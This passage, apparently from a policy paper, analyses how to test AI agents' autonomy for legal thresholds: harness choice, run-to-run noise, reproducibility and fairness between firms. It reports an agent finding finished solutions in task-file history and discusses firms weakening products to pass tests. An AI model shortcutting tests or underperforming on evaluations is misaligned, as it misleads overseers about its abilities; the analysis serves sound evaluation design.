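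METR also saw signs that the product was designed for conversation. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work with a short report to a user who didn't exist, offering to do more if asked. This works in normal use, where the customer can reply, but it may end an autonomy test early. The two benchmarks on which products did well had no user present either, so this can't be the whole explanation. It probably matters more on long tasks, where a customer would normally check in several times.

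Scoring faults can favour either side of a comparison. METR's faulty scoring code penalized correct answers from the products until METR rescored them. On SWE-bench Pro, the main problem is that the original task files included the project's full history, where an agent could find the finished solution. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) reports that, by one count, Opus 4.6 found the solution this way in 21 of 100 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, and that the older SWE-Agent hid the history folder. CAIS removed the history and blocked the main code-sharing site before its runs. A comparison without such precautions may favour a harness that lets the model look up the answer.

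The evidence doesn't support using a model's performance in its developer's product as a measure of its full ability. Opus 4.5 did far better in its own product on one benchmark but no better on METR's tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seems to have done much worse in its own product. A legislature that wants to regulate products could still require tests to use them, but it would have to accept that some of those tests will understate what the models can do.

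### When it is unclear what the product is

A developer can publish a model's weights without selling a harness. P is then undefined, and if the law has no fallback, the model goes untested. Even when the developer does have a product, it may be unclear which harness to test. MiniMax has its own agent product, but it ran its main software benchmarks for M2.5 in Claude Code, a competitor's product, and replaced Claude Code's standing instructions. People who download M2.5 may use it in either product or in something else.

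One fallback is to test open-weight models in the most popular harnesses. Morph describes a September 2026 experiment by the research institute imec, which ran two open-weight models on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks in Claude Code, Codex and a harness called Pi. One model solved 33, 31 and 28 tasks respectively, and the other solved 32, 33 and 32. If that pattern held more widely, the choice among popular harnesses would change the test's result only for models near the threshold. Testers who chose a popular harness would still only be guessing at what a determined user would build.

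A developer's most capable model may be one that only its staff can use. METR says some of the risks it studies, such as AI that speeds up AI research, can arise before any public release. In one forecast it allowed that OpenAI might have used similarly capable models internally about 60 days earlier. A statute could define the product to include any harness that employees use in their work, but the regulator would then need a power of inspection to find out what that harness is. METR, by contrast, relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and did not verify this.

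Large developers also put one model into several products. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks about building financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. That is about 16 tasks against 8, so chance may account for part of the difference. Still, a firm that could choose which product to submit would choose the weaker one. The law should therefore count the highest score among all the products that contain the model. This would be a search for the strongest known harness, limited to those products.

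Sometimes another company sells a better harness than the model's developer does. In its own tests, Augment Code found that its harness, Auggie, scored 2 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5. Augment Code's *Auggie beats Claude Code on cost and quality* reports 61.8% for Auggie and 59.9% for Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Gaps this small hardly justify a legal rule, but a larger one might put a model over the threshold in a product its developer has never seen.

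The natural answer is to treat the combination as the other company's product and make that company test it. This puts the duty on the firm that created the extra ability and can stop selling it. The rule works badly when a volunteer wrote the harness and gives it away, because there may be no sale to restrict and no money for a test. The model's developer might then be the only one able to act, by cutting off access to the model.

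The developer may also update its product during the test. MiniMax used version 2.0.64 of Claude Code for tests it published in early 2026. A Snorkel AI leaderboard, which includes models from that autumn, lists version 2.1.280. If Anthropic skipped few version numbers, it released a new version about once a day. METR's evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks, so by the time the regulator finished a test, customers would often have a newer version.

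Testing every version is therefore not feasible. A workable rule would attach the score to a numbered version and require a new test when the developer changes the model, the agent loop, the memory or the tools. Many updates only fix a menu or a typing error, and the developer could certify those itself. But small changes to a prompt can also affect the score, so the regulator would have to run surprise checks on the current version too.

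### Weakening a product to pass

These problems arise even if the developer is trying to sell the best product it can. A threshold gives it a reason to sell a weaker one for a while. It could ship a harness that stops after a modest number of steps, forgets earlier work or asks for approval at every turn, then remove those limits once the model had passed. It might not need to send customers new software, because many products let the developer switch features on from its own servers.

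The change could be small, since a few points of success rate can decide which side of the threshold a model is on. A slightly smaller memory or a tighter time limit might be enough, and the firm could truthfully say that the change saved money. Zhang and colleagues name "adversarial harness selection" as a problem that disclosure alone may not solve.

Competition limits a developer's ability to weaken its own product for the test more than it limits tuning against a reference harness, because customers notice when the product gets worse, and some will leave. A firm could hardly keep its main product weak for a year, but it could hold back a feature for the few weeks of a test, and a new model has no customers yet to complain.

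Energy tests of televisions are a close parallel, because regulators tested the sets as shipped. The American test measured a set's power use in its default picture setting while it played a standard ten-minute video. In 2016 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, reported that some sets from Samsung, LG and Vizio turned off energy-saving features when the viewer changed the main picture setting, often with little or no warning. The official figure was correct for a set that nobody had adjusted. The group estimated that electricity use above the tested level would cost American owners about $1.2 billion. The manufacturers denied wrongdoing, and the group did not accuse them of breaking the law.

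For an AI product, the equivalent of the picture setting is a menu that lets the customer raise the step limit, turn off approvals or choose a higher reasoning effort. A test in the default settings would miss the effects of these changes. The regulator should set every option to the strongest value a customer can choose, and try a few combinations where the strongest value isn't obvious.

The EU's 2019 rules for electronic displays ban products that detect a test and change their behaviour. They also forbid software updates that would increase a display's energy use in the original test, unless the owner agrees first. An AI law could borrow both provisions, but it would have to drop the exception for consent. The owner of a television pays for the extra electricity, whereas the danger an AI law addresses falls largely on people other than the customer, and most customers would gladly accept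 a more autonomous agent.

Enforcement would depend on retesting the product after release. The regulator could buy ordinary subscriptions a month after release and again at random dates, run the product on fresh tasks, and compare the results with the official score. If the score had risen above the threshold, the restriction would apply from then on, whether or not anyone could prove that the firm had planned the increase. Penalties for deception would still require evidence of intent, such as internal messages or a feature that was ready before the test but kept off until the day after.

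## Whether a second laboratory would get the same result

A retest can reveal that a product has become more capable only if its score would otherwise have stayed about the same. But agents' scores move even when nobody has changed anything. For a legal test, getting "the same result" can mean three things:

- One laboratory repeats a run with the same tasks and set-up and gets about the same score.
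- Another laboratory follows the written method and gets a consistent score.
- Both laboratories reach the same legal verdict.

Two laboratories can get close scores and still reach different verdicts. If the restriction applies to models that succeed on at least 50% of the tasks, laboratories that measure 49% and 51% will disagree about whether it applies, while laboratories that measure 85% and 93% will agree despite the larger gap between their scores.

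The EU Code of Practice requires reproducible evaluations. Samwald and colleagues define reproducibility in its glossary as the ability to get consistent results with "the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions", so that others can validate, reproduce or improve on them. A provider may show reproducibility through peer review or by having an independent third party reproduce the results. It may also securely give the EU's AI Office enough of the data, code, documentation, computing environment and elicitation techniques, or use public interfaces, standards and tools.

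This is a weaker requirement than having a second laboratory work from a written method. An evaluator who reuses the original code also reuses its mistakes and may get the same wrong score. A provider can also hand over the files without anyone running them. The glossary doesn't define "consistent", but a statute with a pass mark would need to state how far apart two scores may be.

### Repeating an unchanged run

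*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 15 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer played by another model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 11 of the 15 tasks (0.733) on one run and 13 (0.867) on a rerun of the same configuration. Switching between the four harnesses that come with the benchmark changed GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks (0.267) and Sonnet's by up to three (0.200).

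With 15 tasks, the standard error of a score of 0.733 is about 11 points. None of the differences between harnesses was statistically significant, and the researchers present them only as estimates. One rerun is too few to measure the noise. Both tasks that changed went from failure to success; if one had gone each way, the two scores would have been identical and the test would have looked perfectly repeatable. A single run of 15 tasks can't separate a harness effect of this size from luck.

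A much larger experiment gives a better estimate of the noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At zero, a model should in theory always give the same reply, but rounding errors can change the reply, and they vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The two runs issued different first commands, and only one fixed the bug.

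The noise comes mostly from tasks that a model completes in some runs but not others. *AgentLens* (2026) evaluated one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times, and 16 of the 32 test points gave mixed results. But the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because many of the changes between runs cancelled out.

Results may vary more between runs on long tasks. On one long office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, and the paper attributes such swings to the number of decisions at which runs can diverge. An autonomy test with a threshold of many hours would consist largely of tasks like this, so its noise could exceed what Bjarnason and colleagues measured, especially since their two harnesses never shortened the record of a run.

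### Fresh tasks add more variation

A second laboratory should normally use fresh tasks, since the developer may have seen the old ones. Let pᵢ be a model's chance of success on task i. If a laboratory draws n tasks at random and runs each once, the variance of the score is

(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ) / n

If pᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures the chance variation between runs of the same task, which repeated runs can average out. Results also depend on which tasks the laboratory happened to draw. The variance of pᵢ measures this second source of variation, which rerunning the same tasks does not reduce. The two quantities add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, so the usual formula for the standard error covers both.

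In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, the average score was 34.4% and identical runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For fresh sets of 500 similar tasks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so about half of the variance would come from the choice of tasks. A laboratory with a fixed budget should therefore usually add more tasks before it adds more runs of each.

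### Two laboratories near the threshold

Suppose a system's true success rate is 48% and the threshold is 50%. If every task takes a person 20 hours and b is 1, that is a time horizon of about 18.5 hours against a limit of 20. Two laboratories use the identical harness, and each draws 100 fresh tasks. The standard error is 5 points, so each laboratory has a probability of about 0.38 of finding the system at or over the line. The probability that they disagree is

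2 × 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 0.47

There is also a 15% chance that both wrongly find it over the line. More tasks help, but slowly:

| Tasks per laboratory | Chance that each finds the system over the line | Chance that they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 47% |
| 400 | 23% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 19% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 5% |

Tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours are expensive to write and check, so 2,500 of them may not be feasible. Even with 2,500 tasks, two laboratories would disagree about half the time over a system whose true success rate was exactly 50%. Adding tasks only narrows the range of systems for which the verdict depends largely on chance.

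An uncertainty band would make the doubt about those systems explicit. The restriction could apply when the score is at least two standard errors above the threshold, and the system could pass when it is at least two below. Anything in between would be inconclusive. With 100 tasks, the band runs from 40% to 60%. Two laboratories testing the system at 48% would reach opposite verdicts in fewer than one pair of tests in 500, but each would get an inconclusive result about 92% of the time.

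The statute must therefore specify what happens after an inconclusive result. The first step should be to run more tasks. If the result is still inconclusive, what happens next should depend on the penalty. A criminal court should give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, whereas a licensing authority could reasonably keep the restriction until the developer produces better evidence. The EU Code is cautious in a similar situation. A provider that wants to treat a new model as no riskier than one already assessed must leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and other uncertainty.

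Retests should also add to earlier results instead of replacing them. A system with a true rate of 52% has about a 31% chance of falling below the line in any one test of 100 tasks. If its developer could commission three tests and submit only the lowest score, it would escape the restriction about two-thirds of the time. This is the best-of-many bias in reverse, and requiring developers to report every test would remove most of it.

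### Differences in computing infrastructure

A fault that affects every run in one laboratory can also make its results differ from another's, and adding more tasks won't average out the difference. In the cybersecurity part of the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, British, Australian and EU evaluators ran two open models on the same two benchmarks. They agreed on the temperature, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The models still encountered faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a more capable model would probably have found, so the faults may have lowered the scores.

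Infrastructure problems can also prevent a laboratory from running some of the tasks in a test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models for this reason. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. A written method should therefore state how to count tasks that a laboratory couldn't run.

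The model itself may run differently in different laboratories. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that software bugs or a wrongly configured message format can degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from its overall score. It recommends comparing a small trial with the developer's published results. In a legal test, those results may not be a reliable baseline, because the developer may want a low score. Each laboratory could instead first use the same computers to run an open-weight model whose score is known. This would check the sandbox and the grading, but not the developer's own servers.

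Some instructions don't work on every model. In another experiment, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues asked for temperature zero, but the interfaces of GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the setting, so both models ran at their providers' default temperatures. A regulator that wrote "temperature zero" into a method would have the same problem.

### Why a frozen harness is not enough

Freezing the harness removes the variation between laboratories' versions of it and leaves the rest. If the sources are independent, the standard deviation of a laboratory's score is

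√(s_T² + s_H² + s_I²)

where s_T comes from the tasks and the luck of each run, s_H from differences in the harness and s_I from differences in infrastructure. Suppose s_H is 3 points and s_I is 2. With 100 tasks, s_T is 5, and freezing the harness reduces the total only from 6.2 to 5.4 points. With 2,500 tasks, s_T is 1, and freezing the harness reduces the total from 3.7 to 2.2. A regulator would thus get most of the benefit of a reference harness only after paying for a large set of tasks, and would then find infrastructure the largest remaining problem.

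A frozen harness can also stop working when a provider changes its interface, as the software defect in Starace's study showed. Someone then has to repair the adapter, which makes the test slightly different from the original.

The regulator could reduce the noise further by having the harness handle more of the task, but this can ruin the test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues studied a data-collection benchmark whose harness handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the answer. Seven models submitted byte-for-byte identical results, and on the published leaderboard a script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for two leading models. The test was almost perfectly reproducible because it hardly measured the models. When the researchers returned the harness's decisions to the models and graded the data against the correct records, scores on the same task ranged from 0 to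 1.

### What each rule must archive, and who can rerun the test

Under any of the three rules, the laboratory should keep the complete logs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all settings, as the International Network recommends. Complete logs let another evaluator regrade old runs, much as METR did after finding faults in its scoring. The laboratory's copy may be the only one, because the EU Code forbids providers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test traffic without permission.

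A reference harness is the easiest to rerun, since the regulator has already published its code and prompts. The archive must also include the adapter, a virtual machine image with every software package, and the tasks. A task generator like the one Zhang, Motaali and colleagues use would help, because it builds each task from a number called a seed. Two laboratories that use the same seeds get identical tasks, so differences in the tasks can't explain a gap between their scores. With new seeds, they get fresh tasks of the same kind. Anyone with access to the model could run either check after the regulator had released the seeds.

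Under the strongest-known rule, a second laboratory can rerun the winning harness but probably can't repeat the search that found it. A different team would try different prompts and might well settle on another harness. This matters mainly for a model below the threshold, because that result depends on a competent search having found no better harness. The archive must therefore include the register of methods known on the test date, every configuration the evaluators tried, and their reasons for rejecting the ones they discarded. If the winning harness is a competitor's trade secret, only the regulator or a laboratory under a confidentiality order can repeat the final run.

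The product-harness rule initially lets the most people rerun the test, since they need only a subscription. But an outsider can save only the software on the customer's side, and the developer may keep standing instructions, feature switches and part of the memory system on its own servers. Epoch AI considers leading products such as Claude Code necessary for measuring the most advanced capabilities, but acknowledges that they make results harder to reproduce. A statute could require the developer to keep the tested version running for the regulator, including the parts on its servers, for as long as someone could challenge the result.

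Few public bodies have practised reproducing each other's tests of agents. In the joint exercise, the three sets of evaluators started from the shared settings and then varied different things. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the United States did not take part, and found no later joint exercise published by the network.

### When the model changes or disappears

If the model is available only on its developer's servers and the developer withdraws it, nobody can repeat the test under any of the three rules, even with an archived harness. A court can still use the logs to check the grading and look for dropped connections or runs that ended too early. If the model's weights are open, any laboratory with enough computing power can repeat the test years later.

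The EU Code requires providers to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture and evaluations for at least ten years after they put it on the market. That provision doesn't require them to keep the weights, so the model itself may not be preserved. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier case for the model's safety, it must update its report before releasing the change, but the new assessment doesn't let anyone recheck the old one.

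A law with criminal penalties should go further and require the developer to preserve the tested weights and the software that serves them. Anti-doping authorities keep a sealed second sample for a similar reason. The regulator could hold a copy, but would then have to guard it. Or the developer could keep the copy and give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the files on the day of the test. An inspector could later check the stored files against the hash, but would also have to watch the developer load them, because a hash doesn't show which model is answering requests on a remote server.

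A developer that deleted the only copy of a model after a failed test should not be able to challenge the result on the ground that nobody can repeat it. But if a regulator first brings a case after the preservation period has ended and the developer has destroyed the only copy, the regulator should have to prove the score from the logs alone.

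## Whether firms are treated equally

Even if two laboratories agree on a model's score, its developer may object that the harness suits a competitor's model better. Whether that objection is fair depends on what equal treatment means. It could mean testing every firm's model with the same harness, tasks and budget, or measuring every firm's model equally close to its best performance.

In educational testing, fairness can mean equitable treatment or access. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) lists both among several views of fairness from the American professional standards for tests. Access is an "unobstructed opportunity" for test takers to show where they stand on whatever the test measures. Giving all pupils an exam in very small print treats them alike, but it denies access to a pupil with poor eyesight.

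If the harness in an autonomy test suits one firm's model and hinders a competitor's, the test is unfair to the first firm, because its model will appear more autonomous by comparison. The developer of the hindered model knows that model best but, unlike a pupil hindered in a school exam, has no reason to report the problem.

### Why one harness may not satisfy both

Let B*(M) be model M's score under the strongest-known rule. The model's shortfall in harness H is

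D(M, H) = B*(M) − B(M, H)

The first sense of fairness requires the same H for every model, and the second requires the same D. A single harness can meet both requirements only if it holds every model back by the same amount. That is doubtful, given Starace's results for Gemini and Claude Haiku and METR's preliminary finding that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did better in different harnesses.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, provide a sharper example. They ran five models in four general harnesses, and also ran Claude and GPT in their developers' own products. These are four of the results on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a newer version of the command-line benchmark, with the products added:

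| Model | OpenHands | PI | Developer's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | 49.2% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 55.6% (Codex) |

With a 50% threshold, a regulator using OpenHands would restrict Claude but not GPT, and one using PI would do the reverse. GPT's change of verdict could easily be due to chance, because it was only one task short of the threshold in OpenHands. Claude's drop from 36 successes to 19 is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

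Judging by the logs, a harness may suit one model and hinder another because of its rules for stopping commands and runs. PI sets no time limit on a command unless the model asks for one. GPT set limits on most commands, but 34 runs in PI, across two benchmarks, got stuck in a command that never finished. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions. That rule ended 55 runs, including 48 by Kimi K3, which kept requesting a file edit without supplying the text. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but sent the same faulty edit four times, and OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI.

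Testing each model in its developer's own product doesn't guarantee that models come equally close to their best scores either. Claude got its best score in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, while GPT never got its best score in Codex. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude scored 7.9 points below its best when run in Claude Code, and GPT scored 4.8 points below its best in Codex.

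Other studies found smaller effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent with four models on about 450 software tasks. Eight of the twelve differences between pairs of harnesses were within 5 points. On a harder set of tasks, changing the harness altered about as many individual results as repeating the run with the same harness. But OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, and on the harder set it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

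*Harness-Bench* found no harness that was best for all ten of its models. However, choosing the best harness for each model, instead of the best shared one, raised the share of tasks with full credit by only 2.5 to 2.7 points and hardly changed average scores. A well-chosen shared harness may therefore be roughly fair to most firms. It could still be very unfair to a few, and even 2.5 points matter to a firm if they put it over the legal threshold while a competitor stays just below.

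Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, faced the same choice when they maintained a public collection of more than 70 tests for the Inspect framework. Trying every elicitation technique on every model is infeasible, so for consistency they added no special elicitation for any model. They acknowledge that a plain prompt may favour some models. Researchers comparing models can accept that compromise more easily than a firm facing a legal restriction can.

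### Measurement invariance

Test theory has a precise way to express the second meaning of fairness. A test is measurement-invariant if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

where X is the score, θ the ability and g the group. *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability* illustrates a violation with a mathematics problem set out in words. If girls generally read better than boys, a girl may be more likely to solve it than a boy who is equally good at mathematics, so the problem partly measures reading.

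In an autonomy test, θ is the model's capability, g is its developer and X is its score in the prescribed harness. Invariance requires the harness to hold equally capable models back equally. The harness may still hold weak models back more than strong ones, because a legislature can allow for that difference when it sets the threshold.

Giving everyone the same questions doesn't ensure invariance, as *Values in Psychometrics* points out, and courts have disagreed about whether IQ tests are biased. In *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal court in 1979 barred California from using IQ tests to place Black children in special classes for pupils with intellectual disabilities. A year later, a federal court in Illinois examined much the same tests, found only a handful of suspect questions and let Chicago keep using the tests. A statute on AI should therefore specify how to check its test for bias,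 since courts could otherwise reach conflicting conclusions.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, a 2025 position paper, makes the objection for language models. It argues that nobody can assume invariance between models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. A benchmark may still rank models usefully, but that isn't enough to call its score a measurement.

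A regulator can check for invariance only if it has an independent estimate of capability. Examiners usually estimate a pupil's ability from the rest of the test and look for questions on which equally able pupils from different groups score differently. This method would miss a harness that hinders one firm's model on every task, because the estimate of the model's capability would come from the same harness. The regulator would have to run models from each developer in several other harnesses and compare how much worse each model does in the test's harness.

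*When Agents Fail* (2026) uses a similar measure, scoring each harness against a model's best observed harness. OpenCode scored highest, with similar results for all three models. A regulator might have chosen OpenCode on that evidence, but it would have given the Qwen model in *What Does a Harness Buy?* an advantage of 8 or 9 points. Three models are therefore too few to check whether a harness treats models equally.

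A regulator could fix the causes of some of these differences. The Qwen deficit was associated with replies that reached the length limit, and OpenCode doesn't continue such replies. A reference harness could continue them and put a default time limit on commands. These changes would apply to every firm and would probably remove some of the largest differences in shortfall, although not those that come from a model's training.

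### How far harnesses agree on a ranking

If different harnesses put models in the same order, the choice of harness would at least not favour one firm over another in the ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this agreement with 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. They fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in success into several parts, and calculated

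ρ = (V_M + V_MT/n) / (V_M + V_MT/n + V_MH + V_E/n)

V_M is the variance from lasting differences between models, V_MT from models suiting particular tasks, V_MH from models suiting particular harnesses, and V_E from everything else, including luck. The number of tasks is n. All the variances are on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

ρ is the expected correlation between models' results in two randomly chosen harnesses on the same tasks. A value of 1 means the harnesses agree completely. With very many tasks, the formula reduces to V_M / (V_M + V_MH), so ρ would be 0.5 if models varied as much in how well they suited a particular harness as in the ability they carry from one harness to another.

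The estimates ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of live websites, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals are wide because each benchmark had results from only two or three harnesses, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The two intervals don't overlap, though, so agreement probably does differ between the two benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise a related measure of how reliably Online Mind2Web ranks models only from 0.148 to 0.153. Fixed pairs of model and harness are much easier to rank, with reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 across the nine benchmarks. These rankings therefore give better support to a law that restricts products than to one that makes claims about the underlying models.

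A low ρ can also mean that the models are close in strength, since V_M is then small. This makes the finding more relevant to a legal test, because most disputed cases will involve such models near the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that rankings are more stable. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 tasks in AI research and development, using Claude Code, each model's own harness and OpenCode. The three models ranked in the same order in each setup. This evidence is direct but limited, because three models that differ clearly in strength will usually keep their order.

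*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used far more data, from eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and over 70 model configurations, to predict an agent's result on a full benchmark from a subset of its tasks. For agents in a harness that was absent from the earlier data, the best methods still predicted the ranking well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.95 when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time. Their score predictions got much worse, with the share of variance explained falling from 0.90 to 0.65.

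This contradicts Hardy and colleagues less than it seems to. Each agent in Ndzomga's data is a model paired with a harness, and the pairing is the same in the subset and the full benchmark. The study therefore shows that a subset of the tasks can rank agents about as well as the full benchmark does. It doesn't test whether the models would rank in the same order if they were all run in another harness.

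### Why a stable ranking does not settle a threshold

Suppose three models score 40%, 48% and 56% in one harness and 52%, 60% and 68% in another. The ranking is the same in both, but a rule with a threshold of 50% applies to one model in the first harness and all three in the second.

The formula for ρ leaves out V_H, the variance from some harnesses being better for every model, because a shift that is equal for all can't change their order. It can still take a model over a fixed line. With very many tasks and one randomly chosen harness, the corresponding measure for scores is

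Φ = V_M / (V_M + V_H + V_MH)

The reliability measure for absolute scores is never higher than the one for rankings. Hardy and colleagues found it lower on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero no matter how many tasks they assumed. They conclude that these benchmarks can't support reliable absolute scores.

That conclusion is a little too pessimistic for a reference harness. If the statute names the harness and the legislature sets the threshold after seeing how existing models score in it, V_H no longer counts as error. V_MH remains, and it can be large for a single firm even where rankings mostly agree. Claude Opus 4.5's 36-point gain in Claude Code came on CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark with the highest agreement.

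A legislature could avoid fixed thresholds by restricting, say, the three highest-ranked models. But that law would always restrict three models, however harmless they were, and a firm could escape the law because its competitors had released more dangerous models.

### Three firms and a 50% threshold

An invented example shows how the three rules would treat different firms. The figures are success rates on the same tasks and, for simplicity, have no measurement error. Firm C publishes its model's weights and sells no product.

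| | Reference harness | Own product | Strongest known harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 46% | 55% | 58% |
| Firm B | 52% | 51% | 56% |
| Firm C | 44% | none | 53% |
| Firms over the threshold | B | A and B | A, B and C |

Under the reference-harness rule, the restriction applies only to Firm B, which has a strong complaint. Firm A's model is more capable at its best, and A's customers already get 55% from it. In the reference harness, A's model falls 12 points short of its best score, B's 4 and C's 9. All three firms were tested in the same harness, but B alone was restricted because the harness suited its model better than the others. Firm A can fairly reply that everybody knew the harness in advance, provided that A didn't train its model to do badly in it.

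Changing the threshold wouldn't remove B's complaint. A threshold of 45% would cover A as well, but B scores highest in the reference harness, so any threshold that covers A also covers B. The legislature therefore couldn't set a threshold in this harness that restricts only the most capable model, Firm A's.

The product-harness rule catches Firms A and B. Both can complain about Firm C, whose model goes untested although anyone who downloads the weights can reach 53% with the right harness. Testing C's model in a popular harness instead might not help them, since it could score as low there as it does in the reference harness. Firm A can also complain that it is penalized for good engineering. If it sold the same model in a harness that suited the model as poorly as the regulator's does, the model would score 46% and would not be caught. This complaint is weaker if the law's purpose is to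 restrict what customers can buy.

If the test uses the strongest known harness, the restriction applies to all three firms, and by definition no model has a shortfall. Firm C has the best complaint, because it may not have known about the harness that took its model to 53%. A dated public register of harnesses and time to comply would address most of that complaint. Firms A and B have little to object to, since their own products already exceed the threshold.

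The last column also assumes that evaluators searched equally well for the strongest harness for each firm's model. If they had spent two months on Firm A's model and two days on Firm C's, they might have recorded 49% for C, and Firms A and B would have the same complaint as under the product-harness rule.

### What a search costs small firms

Running the tests is fairly cheap by the standards of AI development. Ndzomga puts the median cost of evaluating one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, although a single run on one of them can cost as much as $2,829, and describes such costs as a barrier for independent researchers and small laboratories. Running all the agents on the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied cost over $47,000, but they estimate that a better allocation of runs would rank the agents about as reliably for about $19,000.

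Searching for the strongest harness takes many more runs. Suppose evaluators try 20 versions of a harness on 75 tuning tasks, then run the best one on 400 fresh tasks, for a total of 1,900 attempts. At the prices Li and colleagues recorded in PI, this would cost about $9,000 for GPT-6 Astra ($4.66 per task) and $39,000 for Claude Opus 5 ($20.28 per task). Longer tasks would probably cost more, and the evaluators' salaries would be extra.

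A company that trains leading models would hardly notice these sums. They matter more to a university group, or to a start-up that modifies someone else's open-weight model and has to test the result. Under the reference-harness rule, such a firm would pay only for the final runs. Giving every model the same search budget in dollars would favour the firm with the expensive model, because the evaluators could try fewer harnesses on it.

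### The firm that searches harder

If each firm does its own search for the strongest harness, the more careful firm is at a disadvantage. For example, two firms might have identical models that could score at most 56% on the test. One spends a month on elicitation and reaches 54%, while the other spends a week and reaches 48%. If the threshold is 50%, the restriction applies only to the first firm, although the models are equally dangerous.

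Under this arrangement, each dangerous ability that a developer's safety researchers found in its models could bring a restriction on the company. Managers would have a reason to give the researchers less time and computing power, so the law could leave everyone knowing less about what the models can do.

A common standard of effort would help treat firms equally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to extrapolate its elicitation resources to those available to the relevant threat actors. That standard could apply to firms of any size, but the assessment notes that the developer could say more about what those resources are. A statute would need definite figures, like those in the EU Code's description of an outside attacker.

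Spending the same effort on each model still doesn't bring them all equally close to their best performance. Evaluators have had years of practice with Claude and GPT, and many public harnesses were built around popular models, so a month's work will probably bring those models closer to their best than an unfamiliar one. The regulator could give unfamiliar models extra time, or work on each model until the same number of attempts at improvement have failed. Both approaches would treat the models differently in order to measure them more equally.

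Sharing discoveries would reduce the penalty for searching. If a firm finds a better general method and reports it, the regulator could try that method on every firm's model, so the finder's score would not be the only one to rise. This works less well for a harness fitted closely to one model, and a firm may not want to give a valuable trade secret to its competitors.

### Who should pay for and run the search

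The firm under test should not run the decisive search or hire the evaluator, because the evaluator would want the firm's business again. A regulator could appoint one laboratory to test all models of the same generation, so that the same people apply the same standards to each.

Competitors could help, because they have a strong motive to show that a rival's model was tested too leniently. The law could let them submit harnesses during the challenge period if they can already use the model through downloaded weights or a programming interface. The appointed laboratory would run the harnesses itself and read the logs, since a competitor would also gain from submitting one rigged to raise the model's score.

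Developers whose models need testing should pay most of the cost, but not by the hour. An hourly fee would give them another reason to want a short search, and they would pay most for models whose abilities are hard to bring out. A fixed fee that rises with revenue or training computation would avoid both problems. The US Food and Drug Administration charges companies for reviewing drug applications and can waive the fee for a small company's first application. An AI regulator could do something similar.

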